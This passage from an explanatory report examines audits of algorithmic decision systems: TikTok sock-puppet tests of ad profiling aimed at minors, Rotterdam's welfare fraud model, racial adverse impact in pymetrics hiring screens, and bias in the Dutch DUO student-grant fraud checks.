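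*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different cues for the same group changed models' answers in different ways, so the results of a test based on names may not hold for other cues, such as dialect. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from their applications and found that the impact ratios barely changed. A simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what was left. A hiring tool that ignores names could therefore still score a group lower because of the jobs its members tend to have held.

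These experiments all tested general-purpose models with instructions that the researchers wrote. As far as Gaebler and colleagues know, the Texas district does not use algorithms to evaluate candidates. An employer's product may use a different model, instructions and cut-off, and the employer's applicants will not be evenly matched. Derek Mobley could not learn from these results why Workday's customers rejected him.

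### Simulated accounts on TikTok

A recommendation feed depends on what the user has watched before, so an auditor has to supply a viewing history as well as an input. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) did this with fake TikTok accounts, known as sock puppets, to check compliance with the EU's Digital Services Act. The act bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling.

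Each pair of accounts had a "minor" aged 16 or 17 and an "adult" aged 20 or 21, with the same gender and interest, both located in Germany. A program spent a day searching for videos on the account's topic and watching, liking and saving them. Then, for ten days in December 2025, both accounts in each pair watched TikTok's main feed for an hour a day at the same time. They engaged with videos on their topic and skipped the rest.

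The researchers dropped a fourth pair of accounts, interested in politics, because its videos were too hard to classify. TikTok showed the other six accounts 7,095 videos, and an AI model classified 1,346 of them as advertising. Some were formal advertisements, which companies pay TikTok to show. The others were promotions by influencers or brands, mostly unlabelled, for which TikTok receives no payment. Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model about the type of advertising in about nine out of ten.

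To measure profiling, the researchers took the share of an account's advertisements that matched its interest. They then subtracted the share on the same topic for accounts of the same age with other interests. For the minor interested in beauty, 136 of 148 influencer and brand promotions were about beauty (92%), compared with 5 of 89 for the other two minors (6%). The profiling effect was therefore 86 percentage points.

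| Interest | Formal ads seen by minor | Formal ads seen by adult | Profiling effect in other promotions, minor | Profiling effect in other promotions, adult |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beauty | 21 | 6 | 86 points | 60 points |
| Fitness | 0 | 301 | 84 points | 67 points |
| Gaming | 7 | 208 | 93 points | 87 points |

Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the ban because its formal advertisements to minors showed no consistent profiling, but they had only 28 such advertisements to examine. Three of the seven shown to the gaming minor were about gaming, compared with two of the 21 shown to the other minors. They report this difference as statistically significant, but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, shows that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. The sample is too small to establish either compliance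 or a breach.

The evidence about the other promotions is much stronger. The Act defines an advertisement as something a platform is paid to show, so the ban does not cover these promotions. The paper describes their profiling to minors as five to eight times stronger than that of formal advertisements to adults. The gap is far smaller when the comparison is with the same kind of promotion shown to adults, as the table shows. TikTok may not be targeting minors with promotions. An account that likes make-up videos gets more make-up videos, and some of those are unlabelled promotions. The researchers want the law to cover this content however it reaches minors, so their argument does not depend on TikTok's intent.

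Because the design has only one account for each combination of age and interest, it cannot fully separate the effect of age from the quirks of individual accounts. For instance, the adult fitness account saw 2,341 videos and the younger one saw 876, largely because the adult's videos were shorter. Real teenagers, unlike the simulated ones, also have several interests and years of viewing history. Simulated teenagers also cannot show whether the promotions lead anyone to buy something or feel worse about their body.

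### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consultancy Accenture helped build the model, which turned 315 facts about a person into a score between 0 and 1. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, while others had their homes searched by investigators, who reportedly counted toothbrushes. People could lose their benefits over small errors.

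Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, spent nearly two years trying to obtain a system like this. Its reporters sent freedom-of-information requests to governments across Europe. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, Rotterdam gave them the most access. It first sent the code used to train the model, a list of the variables and its own evaluations, then the model itself after months of negotiation. The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds, but sent charts summarising it. The reporters found the actual records, without names or postcodes, in the source code of the file containing the charts. Rotterdam said this should not have happened and asked them to delete the data. They kept it for the analysis because they judged this to be in the public interest, and planned to delete it after publication.

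Because the reporters had the model, they could change any input. To test gender, they scored two copies of the records that were identical except that everyone was male in one and female in the other. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above the cut-off for the riskiest 10%. Age had a larger effect, with the average score rising from 0.45 for the oldest people to 0.56 for the youngest. When the reporters jointly changed the variables that measure Dutch proficiency, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be above the cut-off as people with good Dutch. Language is an imperfect proxy for ethnicity in the Netherlands.

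The reporters also compared groups as they appeared in the records, and the two methods sometimes gave very different answers. Parents were over-represented among the high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7, but when the reporters changed everyone to a parent of one child, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from things that go along with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Comparing selection rates would have missed the effect of gender. In an artificial dataset built to resemble the records, men were slightly more likely than women to be above the cut-off, even though changing a person from male to female clearly raised the score.

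Changing one feature at a time is hard because many features are linked. Someone with two children must also count as a parent, for example, and the reporters found more than 130 such links. Some of the people they created were still implausible, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The reporters also changed several features at once, guided partly by interviews with more than a dozen people who had been through fraud investigations. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be above the cut-off as a single Dutch man. The interviews gave affected people some influence over what the reporters tested, which none of the hiring experiments did.

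This ratio describes scores, which only partly determined whom Rotterdam investigated. The city ranked people by score, so whether it investigated someone also depended on everyone else's scores. It also chose some people at random and others through themed investigations. The training data came from people the city had already investigated, about half of whom had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, although being young raised a person's score. The reporters did not know which people had broken the rules, so they could not calculate error rates for each group. Rotterdam's own evaluation found that the model was 50% better than picking people at random.

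The city accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had already stopped using the model in 2021. By then, external auditors had found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data it used could bias its results, according to the WIRED and Lighthouse story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

### Testing without permission

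Rotterdam knew who was asking for its model, but TikTok did not agree to the fake accounts, and its terms of service prohibit automated data collection. As with invented résumés, asking the operator for permission could spoil the test, and the operator could refuse. When the operator arranges the audit, there is another risk that it will use the audit to make its practices look legitimate, which Meßmer and Degeling (2023) call "audit-washing" in *Auditing Recommender Systems*.

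Deceiving people with invented applicants can do more harm than taking up their time. Urman, Smirnov and Lasser (2023), in *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing*, point out that landlords and recruiters in traditional audits often never learn that they took part in a study. Telling them afterwards can do further harm, for instance if a recruiter realises that they turned down a minority candidate. Social scientists generally accept these harms, partly because there is often no other way to document discrimination.

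Christian Sandvig, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that the case for testing software is even stronger, because a large platform probably won't notice the test, while the discrimination it might reveal could affect far more people. Fake accounts can still affect others slightly, for example by adding likes to videos, which is partly why Solarova and colleagues kept the number of accounts small.

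The auditor often faces the greater danger. According to the digital rights group EFF, the US government had interpreted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law meant to punish hackers, so broadly that a researcher who gave a job website a false first name could have committed a federal crime. Sandvig and other researchers who wanted to test job websites for discrimination challenged the law in *Sandvig v. Barr*, filed in 2016. In March 2020 a federal court in Washington ruled that breaking a website's terms of service is not a crime under the Act. *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the court then dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the Constitution protects such research. The Supreme Court later read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*. The ACLU's *Statement on Supreme Court Decision Removing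 Hurdles to Online Civil Rights Testing* interprets that decision to mean that breaking terms of service alone does not create liability under the Act.

Companies can still threaten to sue on other grounds, and a researcher may not be able to afford to defend even a case they would win. Urman and colleagues cite AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that Meta pressured into ending a study of Instagram. Sandvig therefore wants a broader right to audit, which would stop platforms from using their terms of service to prohibit independent research. European law partly provides such a right. Solarova and colleagues say that Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act permitted their breach of TikTok's terms because they were studying a systemic risk.

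Platforms object that their servers are private property. Sandvig recalls one company comparing data collection to walking into a shop and digging a hole in the floor "for scientific purposes". This seems a weak comparison for a test that uses six accounts and damages nothing. A more practical worry is that a competitor could use the same methods to copy data for profit. Urman and colleagues describe a platform whose representative welcomed a study but said the ban had to stay for this reason. A right limited to research in the public interest would address much of this, though someone would have to decide who qualifies.

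Urman and colleagues support easier access but dispute Sandvig's assumption that researchers are a uniform and benevolent group. Sandvig suggests that professors with permanent jobs should take the legal risks. Urman and colleagues reply that white men are over-represented among these professors, so problems that matter more to other people may go untested. They also point out that researchers mostly audit online platforms because those are the systems they can access, while systems for hiring, policing and immigration get less scrutiny although the stakes are at least as high.

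Protection from lawsuits would do little to solve that last problem. Nobody can open a test account with a welfare fraud model, and an outsider who sends fake résumés to an employer sees only the employer's reply, which may reflect a recruiter's decision as much as the software's. Auditing these systems requires a right to obtain the model or its records. Freedom-of-information laws give outsiders some right to records from public agencies, but generally none to records from private employers. Even in Rotterdam, officials released key information by accident (Feathers, 2023, *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*).

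## Analysing an operator's own decision records

An auditor with records of past decisions can see what happened to real applicants rather than invented ones. Private companies rarely share such records, but pymetrics, a vendor that uses online games to screen job applicants for large employers, did. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made through pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, about half of which had annual revenues above $5 billion. The employers are the operators in this case, but pymetrics held the records for all of them, so the researchers could track the same person across employers.

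### From games to a recommendation

An employer that uses pymetrics sends its applicants to a website where they play 12 or 16 short games. The games are meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust, planning and willingness to take risks. The software turns each person's play into a set of numbers and stores them. If the person applies for another job through pymetrics within 330 days, the company reuses the stored results.

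To build a model for a job, pymetrics has at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that job play the games. The model learns to tell their play apart from that of people chosen at random from pymetrics's database. It therefore scores applicants from 0 to 1 on how closely they resemble current employees, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, it recommended 58% of the applicants for a position.

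The records do not show whom the employer then chose to interview or hire. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for staff to read. This is reasonable, but some employers may have considered people whom pymetrics did not recommend. The researchers also tested only the basic cut-off, while some employers divided the recommended applicants into tiers. A group that does well at the basic cut-off may do worse at a stricter one.

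### Testing each job for adverse impact

The researchers began with the applicants for each position who had stated their race, and excluded positions with fewer than 30 such applicants. The first condition for adverse impact was an impact ratio below 0.8.

The second condition was that chance should be an unlikely explanation. Suppose a model recommends 150 of 300 white applicants and 117 of 300 Black applicants. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.39, so the impact ratio is 0.78. A two-sample z-test starts by assuming that both groups have the same underlying chance of a recommendation, and estimates it from everyone together: 267/600 = 0.445. The typical size of a gap that chance would produce, known as the standard error, is then

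√(0.445 × 0.555 × (1/300 + 1/300)) ≈ 0.041

The actual gap is 0.11, or 2.7 standard errors (z = 2.7). The researchers used a threshold of 1.96, which chance alone would exceed in either direction about 5% of the time. With these selection rates but only 100 applicants in each group, z would be about 1.6, below the threshold.

An auditor who runs hundreds of these tests will get dozens of false alarms even if every model treats the groups alike. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The auditor sorts the tests by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one found, from smallest to largest. The auditor then compares the k-th smallest of the m p-values with 0.05 × k/m, finds the largest k for which the p-value is within this limit, and accepts the first k results. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted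 results should then be false alarms.

Of the 772 positions that the researchers could test for Black applicants, 136 met the first two conditions and 82 remained after the correction. The researchers note that the list of 136 could matter just as much in practice, because a regulator may choose to investigate a single employer.

| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | Extra recommendations if selected at the top group's rate |
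| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 647 |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1,519 |

The 25.9% figure counts all 39,986 applications that Black applicants sent to the 82 positions, including many that led to a recommendation, so it overstates how many recommendations they lost to bias. A better measure of harm is the 11,513 further applications that would have succeeded if the models had selected Black applicants at the top group's rate, about 7% of all applications from Black applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, reports 40,000 lost recommendations, but that figure combines Black and Asian applicants.

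Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it. The researchers did not try to estimate the missing data, and they had no names from which to infer race. They expect they undercounted the harm, since many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. Even where a test was possible, it could miss a large gap. If the system recommended 10 of 15 white applicants and 5 of 15 Black applicants for a position, the impact ratio would be 0.5, but z would be only 1.8. The true number of affected applications is therefore probably higher, though the true percentage could be higher or lower, because people who state their race may differ from those who do not.

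Bommasani and colleagues applied an American test to a worldwide set of applicants, so their results are also not a count of violations of US law. Only 16% of applicants said they lived in the United States, and 54% gave no country. The most common city in the data was London.

### How pooled figures hid the gaps

If the researchers had pooled all the applications, they would have found nothing that called for scrutiny under the four-fifths rule. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90.

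For example, suppose a vendor screens for two jobs, each with 100 applicants from group X and 100 from group Y.

| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Lower rate divided by higher rate | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 | 2.8 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 0.73 | 2.1 |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 | 95 of 200 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

The model has an adverse impact on group Y in the first job and on group X in the second. These gaps nearly cancel when an auditor combines the two jobs. But a group Y applicant whom the model rejected for the first job gains nothing when other group Y applicants are selected for the second.

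Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, says in Smith's *Q&A* (2026) that this is roughly the pattern they found. But the published figures suggest that full reversals were rare, because only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. Dilution probably did more to hide the problem, because positions with large gaps against Black applicants were pooled with many others that had small gaps, no gap or a slight gap the other way.

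Sorting the jobs into broad occupations still hid adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact.

Pooling can also create a gap between groups where none exists. Suppose one employer accepts 80% of applicants from each group and another accepts 20%. If 90 of 100 people in group X apply to the first employer, 90 of 100 in group Y apply to the second, and the remaining 10 in each group apply to the other employer, the pooled selection rates are 74% for X and 26% for Y, an impact ratio of 0.35.

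Testing each job separately avoids both errors, and the US guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule were written for individual jobs. But each test then covers fewer applicants and so misses more real gaps. Auditors who follow the official guidance for New York City's required audits may never run the separate tests, because the guidance appears to call for merging data from different employers.

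### Two earlier audits of the same vendor

Before this study, pymetrics had good reason to present itself as careful. Its researchers had examined 60 models that screened about 400,000 people for 26 North American employers, and they reported an average impact ratio of 0.93 for Black applicants compared with white applicants. The ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10, so some models could have been below 0.8 despite the higher average.

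Pymetrics also paid a team from Northeastern University to audit it in summer 2020. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues call this a "cooperative audit" because the auditors were outsiders but pymetrics gave them its source code and internal documents. The auditors took several steps to protect their independence. Pymetrics paid the university in full, as a grant, before seeing the findings. The auditors kept the final say over what they published, though they had to give the company 30 days to fix any problem before discussing it publicly. They also put the contract and budget online. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

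The auditors checked whether pymetrics tested its models against the four-fifths rule before releasing them, as it claimed. They inspected the files in which the company's data scientists had built seven models, and had the underlying data for one of them. They confirmed that the code calculated the impact ratio correctly and that the models did not use race or gender as inputs. They then played the part of a dishonest employer and fed in manipulated staff data, but could not get a biased model past the checks. A pymetrics data scientist could have skipped the checks and uploaded an untested model. To guard against this, the company used a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors considered these safeguards reasonable and concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

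This verdict is compatible with what Bommasani and colleagues later found. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 past players, with equal proportions from each racial group. Applicants for a particular job may play the games differently, so a model can pass this test and still produce adverse impact in use. Wilson and colleagues saw this risk but could not directly check whether the reference group resembled future applicants. They were somewhat reassured by the company's promise to retest each model on real applicants and replace any that failed, but they did not audit the retests.

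In a later white paper, pymetrics (2023) again said it made "frequent checks" of fairness on real applicants. The 82 positions are reason to doubt how well those checks worked, although Bommasani and colleagues do not report whether the company later replaced any of the models.

Under the contract, the auditors also agreed not to examine combinations of race and gender. pymetrics was interested in exploring them, but US regulators did not recognise such combinations as protected groups. According to the paper, choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations could create grounds for a legal dispute. Bommasani and colleagues did examine these combinations, and found that 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The method may account for part of that figure, because dividing people into more and smaller groups tends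 to raise the top selection rate against which the others are compared.

Bana told Smith that the results surprised her because she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice. She thinks buyers who read that a product has been audited tend to take the claim at face value. An employer that read the 2020 audit closely would have learned that pymetrics had a sound procedure for testing new models, but nothing about the employer's own applicants.

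### Whether the gaps were justified

An employer could still defend these gaps by showing that the games are job-related, but nobody outside the company has established whether they are. Wilson and colleagues, who are computer scientists, considered the question beyond their expertise. They saw a confidential presentation of the company's validation studies and urged the company to publish the results. Bommasani and colleagues had no information on job performance.

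Nobody knows how well the applicants whom pymetrics turned down would have done the job, so the error-rate comparisons that dominated the COMPAS dispute are impossible here. Bana suggests that employers regularly let a random selection of applicants past the first stage, whatever their scores, and see how they do. This would require some extra interviews but would provide evidence that neither audit had.

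The cause of the gaps is also uncertain. The models never receive an applicant's name, race or gender. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having players pop balloons, and she points out that risk may look different to someone living at the poverty line than to someone who has never missed a meal. The staff whose play trains the models may also not be very diverse. She stresses that the study contains no causal evidence.

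Stanford HAI goes too far when it says the tools "increase racial bias". To support that claim, the researchers would need to know how Black applicants would have fared at the same employers under another method, such as having recruiters read résumés. The gaps are real, but another method might have produced smaller or larger ones.

### Rejection by every employer

Each applicant had one identification number across all employers, so the researchers could count how often the models rejected someone for every position they applied for. The researchers call this "systemic rejection". Of the 35,712 people who applied for exactly four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. Of the 522 who applied for exactly ten, 4% were recommended for none. The paper's abstract includes the 4% figure, but it represents only about 21 people.

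Some applicants would be rejected everywhere by chance even if the models had nothing in common. The researchers calculated how often this would happen if every decision were independent. For each applicant, they multiplied the rejection rates of the positions that person had applied for, then averaged the results across applicants. If four positions each rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, the chance of being rejected from all four would be 0.418⁴, or about 3%. The actual rate of systemic rejection was significantly higher than this baseline, whatever the number of applications.

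The way pymetrics works partly explains the excess. Two employers that use the company within the same year usually judge an applicant on the same stored games. Some employers even shared a model, which guarantees an identical score. The researchers found 42 models that served more than one employer, and 142 pairs of employers that shared at least one model. However, few people applied to two employers that shared a model, so most of the excess came from different models that produced similar results.

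Some applicants may also be poorly suited to most of the jobs they apply for, and human recruiters working separately might each reject them. Bommasani and colleagues checked for this using data from an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictional résumés to 108 large US companies. Bommasani's team treated résumés with the same name and other key traits as one applicant. Of the applicants with four applications, 29% heard back from nobody, compared with the 33% expected if the companies' decisions were independent, and the overall pattern was also close to what independence predicts. The team suggests that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be distinctive of screening by a single vendor.

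This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed the résumés to be about equally appealing. If applicants barely differ in quality, their results at different employers should be close to independent, whoever does the screening. Real applicants differ in quality, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of it. The stored games give good reason to think sharing a vendor causes some of the excess, but the study cannot show how much.

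Because the screening was done by software, the researchers could ask pymetrics to run a random sample of 1,000 applicants through 495 models, which would be impossible with recruiters. They got results for 939 of the applicants. Each of the 939 received a recommendation from at least 52 models, though a recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter. People don't normally apply for hundreds of jobs, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. They limited each applicant to models that had screened someone who was also screened by one of the applicant's own models. An applicant would then need about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

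Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared algorithms leave more people without work. If every employer ranks the candidates in the same order, the first employer hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on until the jobs run out. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up unemployed as if each employer had used its own ranking. They also argue that passing a screen does little for someone who does not then get the job.

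Their model differs from pymetrics, which applies a fixed cut-off and leaves the final choice to the employer. It is still a good reason not to treat systemic rejection as a measure of unemployment, especially when the records stop before anyone is hired. The objection is less persuasive about how the burden is shared. If employers all rely on the same stored scores, the same people may be rejected in each round of hiring, whereas they might succeed in a later round if employers judged them in different ways. Bommasani and colleagues cite research linking long unemployment to poorer health and fewer interviews later.

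According to Hedden and Raghavan, one advantage of a shared algorithm is that discrimination may be easier to find and correct. The pymetrics study is some evidence for this, because the researchers would have needed the co-operation of all 156 employers if each had used a different method.

### The terms of access

The researchers obtained the records under a written agreement with pymetrics and published the agreement with the paper. The company had 30 days to review a draft and could require them to remove confidential information, but it could not veto or edit the findings. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problems and have its efforts described in the publication. The agreement gave the researchers about as much freedom to publish as the 2020 auditors had, and far more data on real applicants.

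Other terms favoured the company. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice. The researchers could not share the data without permission, and they had to delete it within a day of the agreement ending, which was set for 31 December 2025. Other researchers therefore cannot check the results unless the company gives them the records too.

The applicants had no part in these negotiations. The agreement lists AI researchers, psychologists, human resources analysts, the company's present and future clients, and "stakeholders" as the audiences for the results. It also forbids the university to identify anyone in the data. This protects applicants' privacy, but it meant the researchers could not tell people they had applied for one of the 82 positions. The paper does not name the employers, so applicants cannot work this out for themselves.

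Harver, which bought pymetrics in 2022, did not respond when Lichtenberg (2026) requested comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data or even from asking applicants about race. This kind of analysis cannot reveal racial disparities at a vendor that keeps no record of race. Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to consider giving researchers a legal right to hiring data, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for data held by large online platforms.

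## Measuring unequal outcomes when ethnicity is not recorded

Bommasani and colleagues could compare Black and white applicants because some employers let pymetrics ask about race, but many operators never ask. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. An auditor checking whether a system treats ethnic groups differently may therefore find no record of who belongs to which group. The same gap affects the bias audits New York City requires of hiring tools.

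A system without ethnicity data can still sort people by ethnicity through proxies. The fraud checks at DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, are an unusually well-documented example. The non-profit Algorithm Audit has examined them both with and without data on students' origins.

### How DUO chose whom to check

The Dutch government pays a grant to students who live away from their parents, and some students claim it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a formula to help decide whom to check. It scored more than 350,000 students, according to Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. The formula involved no machine learning:

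score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the higher vocational levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. Students got more points if they were younger or lived closer to their parents. The adjustment covered certain mismatches between official records of a student's age.

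For example, a 21-year-old who lived 7 km from their parents got 55 points. With no adjustment, this meant a score of 66 for a student on a low-level vocational course and 44 for one at university. DUO rated the vocational student high risk, because the score was 60 or more, and the university student medium risk. Staff then worked through lists of students in order of score and chose whom to investigate, following written instructions. Inspectors visited those students' addresses.

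In 2023, Dutch journalists asked lawyers about the students they had defended against DUO. Of those 376 students, 367 had a migration background, according to Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) ("Preventing Bias"). Students who hire a lawyer may differ from the others DUO accused, so this figure could not measure the disparity, but it was a good reason to look for one. The formula's criteria had been public since 2012, but Algorithm Audit found no sign that parliament, the education ministry, journalists, lawyers or campaign groups had warned DUO about possible bias. DUO had checked in 2019 whether the formula discriminated directly, but had apparently not considered indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact.

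DUO commissioned Algorithm Audit to investigate. In its first report, in February 2024, Algorithm Audit could not test for bias by migration background because the national statistics office had not yet supplied the data. It could test whether the factors in the formula predicted misuse, because DUO had also checked random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017. Misuse was linked to some distances but not consistently to age or type of education. The samples contained only about 14 and 11 cases of misuse, so the test could easily have missed a real link. Even so, European law allows indirect discrimination only if the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, and DUO had little evidence that penalising vocational students was appropriate or necessary.

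### Counting students by origin

In May 2024, Statistics Netherlands gave DUO and Algorithm Audit counts of students by origin for 1,401 groups, such as university students aged 19 or 20, or students DUO had selected for a check. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten. Algorithm Audit therefore never learned any individual's origin, and nobody had to ask students about their ethnicity. The main counts covered every recipient of the grant on a given date, so comparing groups did not require significance tests.

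Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) defines students with a non-European migration background as those born outside Europe or with a parent born there. They made up 22% of the 248,650 recipients in February 2014, 36% of those the formula rated high risk, and 63% of the 2,810 whom staff selected for a check. Compared with students of Dutch origin, they were:

- 2.0 times as likely to get a high-risk rating;
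- 6.2 times as likely to be selected by staff;
- 3.0 times as likely to get a home visit that found nothing wrong.

In absolute terms, staff selected about 3.2% of students with a non-European background and about 0.5% of students of Dutch origin.

Much of the disparity therefore arose in the manual selection that followed the formula. Even among students with a high-risk rating, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but it did not investigate how the disparity arose. The written instructions may explain part of it. They excluded student houses from home visits, for example, and staff considered whether a student lived with relatives or near their parents. Distance therefore counted in both the formula and the manual selection. An auditor who tested only the formula would have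 found only a twofold difference.

The counts also showed how the formula's criteria acted as proxies for background. In 2014, 63% of students at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European background, compared with 13% at university. The share was 42% among students who lived within a kilometre of their parents but had a different postcode, and 11% among those more than 50 km away. Age only partly offset the effects of education and distance, because students with a non-European background tended to be older and the formula gave older students fewer points.

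In 2019, students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating (0.9 times), yet staff were 3.6 times as likely to select them. The 0.9 figure combined two groups that the formula treated differently. Many students born outside Europe, including refugees, had no known parental address, so the formula gave them a score of zero and DUO classed their risk as unknown. Students born in the Netherlands to non-European parents were over-represented among the high ratings. An auditor who saw only the combined figure would have found no problem with the formula, much as pooled figures hid the gaps at individual employers that used pymetrics.

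Nobody can tell from these data whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. DUO found misuse in 39% of its targeted checks in 2014 and 3.6% of its random ones, but the targeted checks concentrated on one group and the random samples were too small to compare groups. Later stages are also hard to judge. DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin, which shows equal treatment but not that the decisions were right. Students won one in four court cases over their grants, according to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*.

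### Apology and compensation

The government acted before it had the origin figures. After the press reports, the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, withdrew the risk profiles and told DUO to check students at random. The consultancy PwC then investigated for the ministry. It had no data on individual students' origins, only migration statistics by postcode, and could not say with certainty that DUO had treated similar cases the same way. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) describes the evidence at this stage as surnames and assessments. On 1 March 2024, Dijkgraaf and the head of DUO nevertheless apologised for indirect discrimination.

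Dijkgraaf called the figures "lamentable" when they arrived in May, the university magazine Ad Valvas reported. The government announced a €61 million compensation plan in 2024. In November that year, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had violated the GDPR, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands* bulletin. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) explains that DUO had given some students higher risk scores without proper justification and had never evaluated how the algorithm was working. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) argues that the profiling also discriminated by socio-economic status, which a comparison by ethnic origin alone could not show.

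Random checks spread the burden equally, but at the 2014 rates, DUO would need to visit almost 11 times as many students to find the same number of cases. The true difference may be smaller, since the students' court victories suggest that some findings from the targeted checks were wrong. A Dutch state commission on discrimination has nonetheless recommended that the government stop data-driven profiling in public services altogether, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

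DUO's *Intern Onderzoek CUB* (2024), the report of its internal inquiry, lists a youth council as part of the inquiry's external governance. Students therefore had some formal place in the process, but this does not show that the students DUO had accused had any say in the inquiry.

### Looking for groups without labels

Most auditors cannot ask a national statistics office to count people for them. Holstege and colleagues therefore tested whether an auditor could have found the problem using only DUO's own records. They used clustering, a family of methods that groups similar records together:

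1. Put all students in one cluster.
2. Find the cluster in which the outcome varies most. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a high-risk rating, the variation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of students with that rating. It is greatest when p is one half.
3. Split that cluster in two, grouping students with similar education, age and distance.
4. Keep the split if both parts are large enough, then repeat.

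Because this procedure looks for differences, it will find some by chance in any dataset. The researchers therefore formed the clusters on 80% of the students and tested them on the other 20%. They also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With three clusters, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.017. In simulations with no real differences between clusters, these precautions kept false alarms to about 5%, though they also made real differences harder to detect. Their general method uses a bootstrap test, which resamples the data many times to estimate how large a gap chance could produce, but for DUO's yes-or-no ratings they used a chi-squared test.

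With this method, Holstege and colleagues found three clusters in the 2014 data. They then used the official counts to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background.

| Cluster | Students | Typical members | Rated high risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56,354 | University students living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
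| 2 | 123,203 | Students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | Vocational students living near their parents | 50% | 41% |

The clusters with more high-risk ratings also had more students with a non-European background, and all the differences in ratings were statistically significant. But the match is loose, since by these estimates cluster 3 contains only about 35% of the students with a non-European background and cluster 2 contains about half. An auditor without the official counts would have learned that DUO singled out vocational students who lived near their parents. To suspect ethnic discrimination, the auditor would also have had to know that those students were more likely to have a non-European background.

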